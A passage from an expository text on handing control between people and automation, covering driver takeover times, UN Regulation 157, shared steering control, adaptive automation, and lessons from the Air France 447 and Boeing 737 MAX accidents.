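A slow takeover can be a careful one, because drivers with a longer time budget use some of it to check their mirrors and adjust their seat. The slowest average takeover in the set came from an experiment in which the request was a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not necessarily aim for short takeover times, and that some of the quickest responses are dangerous, with hard braking or steering.

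Real drivers probably take longer than the mean of 2.72 seconds. In most of the studies, participants took over repeatedly, and practice shortened their times by about a second. An owner who gets one request a month is more like a participant on the first trial than on the fifth. The averages also exclude participants who never responded. On the other hand, all but five of the studies used simulators, where nobody is in danger and drivers may see less reason to hurry. Four companies that tested automated cars on real roads reported 1,143 takeovers, with company averages of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, but their drivers were employees whose job was to watch the road.

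### How many drivers would seven seconds miss?

Experimenters have often given distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control. This is well above the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but the slow drivers are the ones who crash, and their share depends on the shape of the distribution of takeover times.

With a symmetric bell curve, seven seconds is 2.95 standard deviations above the mean, and about 0.16% of takeovers would be later than that. A log-normal curve, which has a long slow tail, fits the published averages better. For a mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, its two parameters are:

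σ² = ln(1 + (*s* ÷ *m*)²) and μ = ln *m* − σ² ÷ 2

With *m* = 2.72 and *s* = 1.45, σ is 0.50 and μ is 0.876. Since ln 7 is 1.946, seven seconds is (1.946 − 0.876) ÷ 0.50 = 2.14 standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale. This implies that 1.6% of takeovers take longer than seven seconds, ten times the share under the bell curve.

This figure is still too low, because 1.45 seconds is the standard deviation of the averages. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers vary around each average. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the standard deviation among drivers in the same condition ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 seconds. If 1.2 seconds is typical, the combined standard deviation is √(1.45² + 1.2²) = 1.88 seconds, and 3.4% of takeovers come too late.

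One experiment in the review found that drivers needed at least four seconds after regaining control to keep collisions below a preset rate. On a seven-second budget, they would have to take over within three seconds, so a driver who first touches the brake after 6.9 seconds has reacted too late.

| Assumed distribution | Not in control after 7 s | Not in control after 10 s | Less than 4 s left of a 7 s budget |
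|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, spread 1.45 s | 0.16% | Under 0.001% | 42% |
| Log-normal, spread 1.45 s | 1.6% | 0.2% | 33% |
| Log-normal, spread 1.88 s | 3.4% | 0.8% | 32% |

These figures are rough. The table may exaggerate how many drivers would be late in an emergency, because some of the slow times come from drivers who had a long time budget and no reason to rush. It also leaves out the people who never responded. Still, a plausible estimate is that about one takeover in 30 would be late with a seven-second budget, which is far too many for a car that has no other way of staying safe.

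### Fixed and adaptive budgets

Researchers disagree about how much time a longer fixed budget should give the driver. The studies that Liang and colleagues list recommend from 5 to 15 seconds, for different roads, speeds and distractions. No single figure can suit both an alert driver on an empty road and a tired one in heavy traffic.

The review also argues that a time budget can be too long. Drivers may take an early request for a false alarm, or go back to what they were doing. Liang and colleagues sketch the relationship as an upside-down U rather than fitting it to data, with the best results when the budget is somewhat longer than the driver needs. The evidence is much better for the rising side of the curve than for the falling side. The decline mostly reflects inefficiency and annoyance, while safety stays high. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

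Their alternative is to set the budget for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The car would predict the takeover time from the traffic, the driver's posture and gaze, and other such information. The buffer is the time left to steer or brake once the driver is in control. Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds from the published recommendations. But in eight of the eleven studies they list, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one the experimenters had tried, so the 6-second figure partly depends on which budgets the researchers chose to test.

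In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, the same team (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested the idea in a simulator. Each of 57 people took over nine times at 100 km/h and steered around a crash ahead. The experimenters varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task, but always gave drivers seven seconds. Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic led to harder braking and closer approaches to the obstacle. Drivers with 5 to 6 seconds left after taking over did best. Most participants wanted more than seven seconds.

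The team derived a rule from the drivers' stated preferences. It adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The rule's average error relative to those preferences was 13% lower than the fixed budget's.

The test of the rule is weak because the preferences it had to match appear to be the ones that produced it, and nobody drove with an adaptive budget. The experimenters also did not vary the buffer independently. The budget was fixed at seven seconds, so drivers had a long buffer only if they took over quickly, and the best results may be due to quick drivers rather than long buffers. Since no buffer could exceed seven seconds, the experiment cannot show that a longer one would do harm.

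The rule also has a flaw at the three-second boundary. A driver whose predicted time is 2.9 seconds gets a budget of 9.25 seconds, while a slightly slower one at 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. The straight line that the team fitted to the same preferences avoids this:

preferred budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14

It gives 8.6 and 8.8 seconds. An average prediction is too short for about half of drivers, so a safer rule would also use a pessimistic prediction, such as a time long enough for 99 in 100 drivers in that situation.

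Whatever formula is used to set the time budget, the driver cannot get more time than the car has. At 110 km/h, a nine-second budget requires the car to have information about the problem 275 metres ahead. A map can provide that for a motorway exit, and a weather service may do so for heavy rain. For an object lying in the lane, the car may have three or four seconds, in which case it has to brake by itself.

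### Light, sound, touch and advance warning

A visual request is the easiest to miss because the driver's eyes are often on something else. Sound reaches people wherever they are looking, and vibration in the seat also reaches someone who is listening to music. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, a driver in a typical experiment took 2.15 seconds to take over after a request with sound, 2.66 seconds after one without sound, and 1.80 seconds after one with both sound and vibration.

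An experiment published in 2019 by Yoon and colleagues, which the review by Liang and colleagues includes, compared every combination:

| Request | Takeover time during a phone call | Takeover time while watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
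| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Two warning channels worked better than one, but adding a third brought no further benefit. The differences were also small compared with the variation between drivers, whose response times had a standard deviation of about a second. Other experiments favour using all three channels. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) describes one by Yun and Yang. The main reason to add a third channel is that drivers can still notice the warning when they are wearing headphones or a thick coat.

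Zhang and colleagues found that takeover requests that also indicate the hazard's location did not shorten takeover times. Such requests might still improve what the driver does after taking over, but the studies of takeover time seldom measured this.

Pandey tried to keep drivers informed before a takeover request. People in a simulator played a game while the car drove, and some of them felt vibration patterns that represented events on the road. Those who felt the vibrations answered more questions about the traffic correctly than those who did not, looked up less often and played about equally well. Such vibrations may therefore help with rebuilding situation awareness, the slowest step in taking over. But the experiment did not measure how well people took over, and a driver who looks up less is more likely to miss events that the vibrations do not cover.

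Requests can also come in stages, with a first warning for the driver to prepare and a second to act. In a recent experiment, which Liang and colleagues summarise, seven seconds between the two warnings gave drivers enough time to understand the situation and left them satisfied. With nine seconds, they turned more of their attention back to their other task. Staged requests suit limits that the car can predict, and the first warning could also include the reason for the takeover.

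### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 because the speed readings no longer agreed. The automatic thrust control also disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the nose is too high for the airflow. Just under four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard.

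Within about two seconds of an alarm sounding, the pilot flying said that he had the controls, which was an excellent response time. But he then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and entered a stall that the crew never recognised.

The cockpit display listed the systems that had stopped working but not the cause, which was that the airspeed readings disagreed. The crew had to infer this at night, in turbulence, with the aircraft already climbing. Guidance bars on the main display also disappeared and came back, at times indicating that the pilot should raise the nose.

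The stall warning was misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers rejected readings from the airflow sensors when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, and raising the nose silenced it.

A usable explanation might have been a single line, such as "Airspeed unreliable, keep present pitch and thrust." It would have given the crew the cause and a safe action to take while they worked out the rest. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, so the aircraft would probably have survived if it had stayed level.

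The interface was only partly to blame. The BEA also criticised the pilots' control inputs, their teamwork and their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. Other crews had met the same icing and kept control, but they had no better explanation either, so their success depended on who happened to be on duty.

Cars could explain why they are handing over control, but there is little evidence on how well this works when the driver has only a few seconds. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems*, propose software that simulates the car's next moves to find situations it could not handle. The software would then either request a handover earlier or avoid one by choosing another route or manoeuvre. A second program would put the reason for the handover into words. They planned to compare a plain beep with an earlier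 request, a later explanation and both together, but reported no results. The order matters because an explanation that follows the beep competes with the road for the driver's attention.

### UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the first international rules for cars that ask their drivers to take over. It covers automated lane-keeping systems on roads without pedestrians or cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

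The car must check throughout the drive that the driver is able to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. It must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of a control that only the driver can reach. Each sign counts for at most 30 seconds. If the car can't detect two, it warns the driver and must issue the request within 15 seconds of starting the warning. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go 45 seconds without a takeover request, but the car is still driving during that time. Unlike a supervised car, it doesn't require the driver to watch the road.

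For a limit that the car knows about beforehand, such as the end of the motorway, it must make the request early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. For an unexpected one, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. At 130 km/h, a request without a response runs like this, if the car does not slow down beforehand:

| Time | What the car must do | Distance covered |
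|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Show a visual request with a sound or vibration, and suspend entertainment on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Make the request more intense and add vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begin the minimal risk manoeuvre and switch on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Come to a stop, braking at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

Manufacturers can allow more than the ten-second minimum. By the estimate above, 99% or more of drivers would have made some input within ten seconds. The rest do not crash, because the car keeps driving during the request and then stops itself. This makes the fixed time limit much less dangerous than it would be in a car that just switched off.

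Suspending the entertainment removes a distraction and draws the driver's attention to the takeover request. But the rule applies only to the car's own screens, so a phone keeps playing, and using a handheld device was among the strongest causes of slow takeovers. Zhang and colleagues recommend forbidding handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent, and suggest moving them to a fixed screen, which is safer. Letting drivers watch films on the built-in display but not on a phone would fit the evidence fairly well.

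The regulation also covers drivers who grab the wheel before they understand the situation. During a request to take over, gripping the wheel switches the system off only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, based on gaze towards the road or mirrors or on head position. This improves on a touch sensor, though someone can look at the road for half a second without taking much in. A driver can also override the system by steering firmly enough, and the threshold depends partly on how attentive the driver is.

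After the driver takes over, the car must not switch to another system that continues to steer or control speed. Drivers who believe they have full control therefore do have it, which avoids the kind of confusion Asiana's crew had about the autothrottle. The car must show that the system is off and also sound a signal, unless the takeover request already included one.

If nobody responds, the minimal risk manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill in the safest place it can reach. A system approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, for example to a hard shoulder. Slower systems may stop in their own lane, which is reasonable in a traffic jam but would be dangerous on a fast road. After such a stop, the driver can't use the system again until they restart the car.

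The handover is weakest when there is a severe failure. The car may then begin to stop immediately, without waiting the ten seconds, and the regulation allows for the possibility that it can no longer meet all the requirements. In that case, the car is only required to aim to make a safe handover possible. The fallback user is still a real safeguard during a severe failure, but has the least time to act.

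The rules for obstacles do not rely on the driver. A car approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect objects 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in just over four seconds at that speed. A distracted driver could not reliably take over in that time, so the car must be able to stop for a blocked lane by itself.

### The market in late 2026

Few drivers have ever used such a system. Honda released the first in 2021, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan, and stopped making the model soon afterwards. Mercedes-Benz followed in Germany in 2022 with Drive Pilot for the S-Class and the electric EQS, and later offered it in California and Nevada. Drive Pilot gave drivers ten seconds to take over, and eventually worked at up to 95 km/h in Germany. BMW introduced Personal Pilot L3, which works at up to 60 km/h, on the 7 Series in 2024.

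In January 2026, the newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because of high costs and weak demand. BMW reportedly dropped its system from the revised 7 Series a few months later. Reuters reported in 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, had developed a system but shelved it before launch.

King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, reviews MB.Drive Assist Pro, a "Level 2++" system that Mercedes now promotes. Drivers can nudge the car through awkward situations while the system keeps working. It operates in many more places than Drive Pilot did, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

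China is moving the other way. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved level 3 versions of two models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for use on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing. Designated companies, not private owners, operate the cars. Volkswagen's level 3 system debuted on two cars for the Chinese market in July 2026 (Carscoops, *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*, 2026). By October, the company's Chinese arm had a permit to test in Hefei and was aiming for deliveries in 2027 (Lambert, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, 2026). In the United States, General Motors plans to start with an updated Cadillac Escalade IQ for the 2028 model year and has given no date for its other models (Walford, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, 2026).

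In late 2026, the cars with such a system are therefore mainly Mercedes and BMW models already sold, and the two Chinese models in their permitted areas. UN approval is also not enough in every country. Britain lists a car as self-driving only after checking, among other things, that it can follow British traffic rules, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

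### Should designers skip level 3?

Frizell and Weir, like some engineers in the car industry, favor going straight from supervised driving to cars that never need a person to take over. The takeover studies support part of their case. Drivers vary too much for any short time limit to suit all of them, and the car can't detect whether a driver who looks ready understands what is happening on the road. Better takeover requests save a few tenths of a second, which is little help to a driver who needs ten seconds.

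However, those studies mostly concern a car that will crash if the driver is late. A car that meets Regulation 157 keeps driving and then stops, so a late response usually causes inconvenience instead of a collision. In normal operation, such a car is already close to level 4. The driver is there mainly to get it moving again, which a remote helper could sometimes do, and to help with severe failures. The objection is strongest where the machine can't reach a safe state, as on Frizell and Weir's damaged warship or on Air France 447.

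Skipping level 3 also has a drawback that its supporters tend to overlook. If level 4 cars are not ready for private buyers, the practical alternative to a fallback user is a supervising driver, who has difficulty staying alert. Mercedes, for example, replaced a system that let drivers look away on a few roads with one that drives almost everywhere but requires them to watch. Nobody has enough crash data to say which approach is safer, because so few level 3 cars have been on the road.

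Speed is a better basis than the level of automation for deciding whether to make the driver the fallback. In a traffic jam, a slow response from the driver does little harm if the car can stop in its lane, and the driver gains time for something else. At 130 km/h, designers should make the driver the fallback only if the car can reach a hard shoulder or another safe place by itself, even after the failures most likely to disable it. A car that can do this reliably has met the main requirement of level 4, and its maker could let the driver sleep.

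## Sharing control and changing the level during operation

A takeover request requires the driver to take on the whole task at once. Engineers can make this transition less abrupt in two ways. In shared control, the driver and the machine steer together, so the driver is already involved when they need to take over. In adaptive automation, the machine does more when the driver is overloaded and less when the driver has little to do. Both approaches need a rule for resolving conflicting steering inputs, because the driver and the machine will sometimes steer in different directions.

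### Blending two commands

The simplest form of shared control is a weighted average:

*u* = *a* × human command + (1 − *a*) × machine command

Here *u* is the command that reaches the motors, and *a* is the person's share of it, from 0 to 1. Trautman reports in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) that many assistive wheelchairs have used this rule. The user points the joystick roughly at a doorway, and software adds a correction that keeps the chair off the door frame. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that a complete handover is the same rule with *a* jumping from 0 to 1. It adds that people usually prefer to keep as much control as possible, which is a reason to blend commands instead of switching.

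Blending two safe commands as a weighted average can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a box lies in the middle of the lane, and the car must pass at least 1.5 metres to the left or right of its centre. The driver steers to pass 2 metres to the left (+2) and the software to pass 2 metres to the right (−2). If they share control equally, the car drives straight into the box. If the driver has three-quarters of the control, the car moves only 1 metre to the left and still hits it. If the driver's share is *a*, the car's offset is 4*a* − 2 metres, so it avoids the box only if *a* is at least 0.875 or at most 0.125, that is, if either the driver or the software has nearly all the control.

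Trautman traces the flaw to the order of the steps. The software settles on its single best path without considering the person, and only then averages. Trautman would have it keep several good paths and multiply the merit of each by its agreement with the person's apparent intention:

agreement = exp(−(*h* − *r*)² ÷ 2*γ*)

In this formula, *h* is the person's path, *r* is the machine's candidate path, and *γ* sets how much disagreement to tolerate. Suppose the software rates passing on the right at 0.6, passing on the left at 0.4 and hitting the box at 0. With *γ* = 4 and a driver steering left, agreement is 1 for the left path and 0.14 for the right. Multiplying each rating by its agreement gives 0.4 for left and 0.08 for right, so the car goes left, although the software alone would have gone right.

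Trautman also proves that linear blending is generally worse on a combined measure of safety, efficiency and agreement. Trautman's own method maximises this measure, so I find the proof less persuasive than the simple case of the obstacle. The method also depends on predicting where the person means to go.

### Feeling the machine through the wheel

A wheelchair user who pushes the joystick forward and feels the chair turn can't tell how much of the turn came from the software. Haptic shared control deals with this by having both parties act on the same wheel or stick, whose position alone steers the vehicle. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe a common version in which a motor works like a spring, pulling the wheel towards the angle that the software has calculated:

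torque = *K* × (machine's angle − actual angle)

The stiffness *K* sets how much authority the machine has. If the software's angle is straight ahead and the driver has turned the wheel 10 degrees, a stiffness of 0.2 newton metres per degree means the driver must hold the wheel against 2 newton metres, which is easy. At ten times that stiffness the driver must hold it against 20 newton metres, and at a high enough stiffness the system is an autopilot.

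Haptic control does not abolish averaging. If the driver's arms also act roughly like a spring, with stiffness *D*, the wheel settles at a weighted average of the two angles, and the driver's share is:

*a* = *D* ÷ (*D* + *K*)

Here, however, the driver can feel the disagreement and change the share at once. When the driver's arms are as stiff as the motor's spring, *a* is 0.5. If the driver tenses up until their arms are nine times as stiff as the spring, *a* rises to 0.9, which is enough to get past the box. This works only if the motor is weaker than the driver.

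Abbink and colleagues contrast this with an aircraft stick on which the automation's commands appear as disturbances. The pilot accepts the commands by holding the stick centred against the force, and adds to them by moving it. The researchers expect pilots to have trouble knowing when to disagree, because the stick's position no longer shows the automation's commands to the aircraft.

### Benefits, conflicts and after-effects

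In a 2005 experiment by Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie, which Abbink and colleagues summarise, guidance through the steering wheel improved lane following by at least 30% and cut the demand on drivers' vision by about 29%. When the experimenters put obstacles in the path the guidance was following, drivers worked harder with guidance than without it and hit more obstacles.

Later designs from Abbink's laboratory at Delft reduced such conflicts. One switches the guidance to the next lane when the driver steers against it firmly enough, and requires less force if the driver has used the indicator. Another makes the steering wheel less stiff around any angle that leads into an obstacle, so that the driver chooses a side and the motor then helps. In a simulator, the second design reduced crashes and led drivers to respond at least a tenth of a second sooner.

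Drivers can also come to depend on the guidance. In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) had 32 people drive a simulator with different kinds of steering support. Some kinds guided the wheel continuously, while others, called bandwidth guidance, acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the lane centre. Both prevented large errors, but drivers kept their lane better with continuous guidance and were more satisfied with it. When the experimenters switched the support off without warning near the end of each drive, lane keeping suffered briefly after continuous guidance but not after bandwidth guidance.

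A short-lived after-effect on a simulated road is a minor problem, but it comes at a bad moment because guidance is most likely to drop out where the road is difficult. Drivers may also respond to the added safety by driving faster. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, found that people on a narrow simulated lane drove about 7 km/h faster with continuous guidance than without guidance, but did not speed up with bandwidth guidance. Bandwidth guidance therefore looks like the safer default for a driver who has to be able to steer alone at any moment.

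Abbink and colleagues concede that most experiments compared haptic guidance with manual driving rather than with ordinary automation, and that few tested what happens when the guidance is wrong. They expected drivers to keep their skills and catch errors more easily with guidance they could feel, but had no proof of this.

The machine's share of control can also vary with the driver's state. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) describes a simulator experiment in which electrodes on the forearm measured muscle activity and software adjusted the steering guidance accordingly. Eighteen people made double lane changes, both while attentive and while distracted. Their workload and risk of leaving the lane were lower with adaptive guidance than with fixed guidance or none. With fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip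 and follow the wheel, which could be a problem when the guidance is wrong.

### What triggers a change of level

Adjusting the guidance to the driver is a small case of adaptive automation. More ambitious systems move whole functions, such as speed control, between person and machine. They need a trigger:

| Trigger | Example in a car | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Traffic merges from a slip road | Affects some drivers much more than others |
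| Performance | The driver has drifted out of lane twice in a minute | Help comes only after performance has dropped |
| Physiological measure | Heart rate or brain activity suggests overload | Signals change fast, and also with speech, movement and emotion |
| Model of the operator | Software predicts that the driver will brake too late | The prediction is only as good as the model |

*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports some support for combining triggers so that one compensates for another's weakness. The review found too little research to recommend a particular combination.

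Whatever the trigger, the designer has to choose the threshold at which the machine switches. Suppose a car estimates the driver's workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100 and takes over speed control above 70. With readings of 68, 72, 69, 71, 68 and 73, it would switch five times in 25 seconds. If it instead takes over above 75 and hands back below 60, it would not switch on the same readings. Waiting briefly to confirm that a change lasts also reduces switching, but it delays the help.

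Frequent switching does harm because the operator has to notice each change, stop what they were doing and remember which tasks are now theirs. Missing a change leads to a mode error. O'Hara and Higgins describe one experiment in which switches in either direction disrupted people playing Tetris. They describe another in which students ran a simulated ground robot, and switching hurt performance when the workload was high, which is when adaptive automation is supposed to help. Several researchers want each setting to last for some minimum time, but nobody has established how long.

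### Does adaptive automation work?

The best-known evidence that temporarily returning a task to people improves their later monitoring comes from a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy. Volunteers did much the same tasks as in Parasuraman's 1993 complacency experiment, with automation monitoring the engines. One group never had to monitor the engines. A second group took over the monitoring for a set period. A third group did the same, but got the automation back only if they had performed poorly by hand. When the automation later failed, the two groups that had taken over monitored about 66% better than the group that had not.

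O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people cope with failures. The result also provides little evidence about sophisticated triggers, since the second group followed a fixed timetable. The benefit may come from a period of manual work, which a designer could schedule without measuring brain activity.

A better test of the trigger used brain activity to decide when one group of students needed help with a tracking task. A control group received the same help at the same times, regardless of their own workload. The first group tracked better and reported less workload, so the timing mattered. Many other experiments compared adaptive automation only with manual work. In a 2007 study, for example, people controlling four drones did 50% better when physiological signals triggered an aid, but an aid that was always on might have helped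 as much.

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves performance, with mixed effects on workload and situation awareness. Most participants were students using simplified simulations. The kind of help also matters, as people in simulated air traffic control did better when the machine gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information or made decisions.

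Nuclear designers have been cautious about adaptive automation. In General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, operators choose between manual, semi-automatic and automatic control of normal operations. If the reactor shuts down suddenly or another abnormal event occurs, the system returns to manual, so the crew loses help as their workload jumps. Adaptive automation is meant to do the opposite, but returning to manual makes sense if the software can handle only normal conditions. NuScale, which designs small reactors, planned a more modest adaptation when O'Hara and Higgins visited in 2016. After a shutdown, the system would silence that reactor's alarms and rearrange the overview display to suit the cause, but the operators would keep control.

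### Learning a model of the driver

In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-centred cyber-physical systems), Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) try to work out in advance when a machine should step in. They start with a simulated driver, based on psychological theories of perception and decision-making, that follows another car along a single lane. A learning algorithm feeds the driver sequences of time headways (the gap divided by the following car's speed) and records how hard it accelerates or brakes. The algorithm groups sequences that lead to the same later behaviour into one state. It then tests its model on random sequences and corrects the model when it finds an error.

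With four levels of headway, the result had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway. A second program treats driving as a game in which the automation has to prevent a collision whatever the modelled driver and the other car do. It produced a controller with three modes:

- In nominal mode, the car accepts the driver's acceleration.
- In advisory mode, it prompts the driver to check the gap again.
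- In intervention mode, it overrides the driver and brakes.

The method resembles Degani and Heymann's check for mode confusion, except that an algorithm builds the description of the user. The guarantee holds only for drivers who behave like the model. No people took part, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues had not yet applied the step that refines the model when a fuller simulation reveals an error. They acknowledge that a real car can observe little of what a driver is thinking. For now, the method is more useful for finding out what information a car would need about its driver than for deciding when to brake.

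### Should the operator decide?

In adaptable automation, the operator changes the level. This makes changes predictable and keeps the operator involved, but it adds a task, often when the operator is already too busy. Busy operators sometimes don't bother to ask for help, and an operator who has collapsed or has not noticed the danger can't ask.

In a 2012 experiment on supervising several vehicles, people performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level of autonomy than when their performance triggered it, but their workload was higher. In a 2013 study of a simulated robot arm, results were best when either the operator or the machine could start a change and the operator could override the machine's changes.

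A good interface can make it easier for an operator to delegate tasks or take back control. One approach, called Playbook after the set plays of a sports team, lets an operator choose a prepared plan such as "search this area" and fill in the place and time, instead of assigning each task separately. In another, modelled on riding a horse, a pilot takes back most of the control by pushing the stick firmly for a while, as a rider does by tightening the reins.

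I think the operator should normally decide on changes that can wait, with the machine offering suggestions. The case for letting the machine act is strongest when the operator has failed to respond and there is no time left. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does something they failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they intend. In a 2014 simulator study of drivers about to steer into a passing car, Inagaki and Makoto Itoh found that taking over the steering worked better than giving an alert or stiffening the wheel, but was the response drivers liked least.

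### The Boeing 737 MAX

Drivers have some reason to dislike a machine that can overrule them, since it may do so by mistake. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty sensor readings. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

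The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, a high reading from either angle-of-attack sensor made MCAS move the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

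A pilot could therefore counter every activation and still lose control by removing less trim than MCAS added. In an invented example, if each activation adds 2.5 units of nose-down trim and the pilot removes 2, the aircraft is as far out of trim after five rounds as after one unopposed activation. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but did not fully reverse the last few activations.

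The crews could see the trim wheel turning and feel the control column getting heavier. But the faulty sensor also triggered the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. None of these warnings identified MCAS or the sensor. Feeling the force was not enough, because nothing indicated its source or that it would return.

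Pilots could stop MCAS with a pair of cutout switches between their seats, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. This also disabled the trim switches on the control wheel, so the crew had to turn the trim wheel by hand. A different crew encountered the same fault on the previous flight of the same Lion Air aircraft. After several activations, the captain used the cutout switches, turned the motor back on, saw the problem return, and cut the motor out again. The crew flew on with manual trim and landed safely.

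The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutout, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about 32 seconds before impact. Two brief nose-up commands followed, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault, so the stick shaker did not activate and the test pilots saw no conflicting readings. On that basis, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance permitted such assumptions.

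The NTSB found that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. On all three flights, including the one that landed safely, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers assess every alert that a fault can trigger, that the FAA develop better ways to test assumptions about pilots, and that cockpits show which action matters most. The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports, but its criticism of the test doesn't depend on how later inquiries divided the blame.

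In November 2020, the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again with changed software. MCAS now compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle rises, and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

### What the interface must provide

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control rooms contain five rules for adaptive automation, which O'Hara and Higgins reproduce:

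1. Define in advance what the person and the machine do at each level.
2. Give operators controls for changing the level.
3. Warn them of a change that they did not request, early enough for them to stop it.
4. Identify what triggered the change and what is now different.
5. Confirm that the change has happened.

A car on a motorway could follow these rules by displaying "Merging traffic: car will control speed in 5 seconds" beside a cancel button, then showing that speed control is on. Emergency braking leaves no time for such notice, so the car can only show afterwards why it braked.

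These rules deal with changes of level, and a designer could follow all five and still build a machine that repeats an action after the operator has reversed it. Systems that share a control with a person need further requirements:

- The person must be able to overpower the machine, including the combined effect of repeated actions. Where the designer deliberately allows the machine to prevail, it should not depend on a single sensor.
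- Switching off the machine's contribution must leave the person's own controls working.
- The interface must show which system is pushing and what evidence it is using.
- Tests of the override must include every alarm that the same fault would set off.

How long an override should last is harder to settle. MCAS waited five seconds and then acted on the same bad reading. But a drowsy driver who jerks the wheel shouldn't lose lane-keeping for the rest of the journey. A reasonable rule is that the machine may act again if a second, independent sensor confirms the danger, and otherwise must request the operator's approval.

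## Remote operators and fleets

The operator who gives that approval does not have to be in the vehicle. Driverless taxi companies employ people in distant offices who answer one car's request for help and then move on to another. This lets a small staff serve a large fleet, but operators start each request without knowing what led up to it, and a single event can make hundreds of cars request help at once.

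### Driving, assisting and monitoring from a distance

*Remote operation of vehicles with an ADS* (2024), a consultation paper from Australia's National Transport Commission, distinguishes three remote roles for people working with vehicles that have an automated driving system (ADS). A remote driver performs some or all of the driving. A remote assistant helps when the ADS cannot handle a situation, for instance by plotting a route around an obstacle, but the ADS still does all the driving. A remote monitor oversees the vehicle's condition, passengers and cargo.

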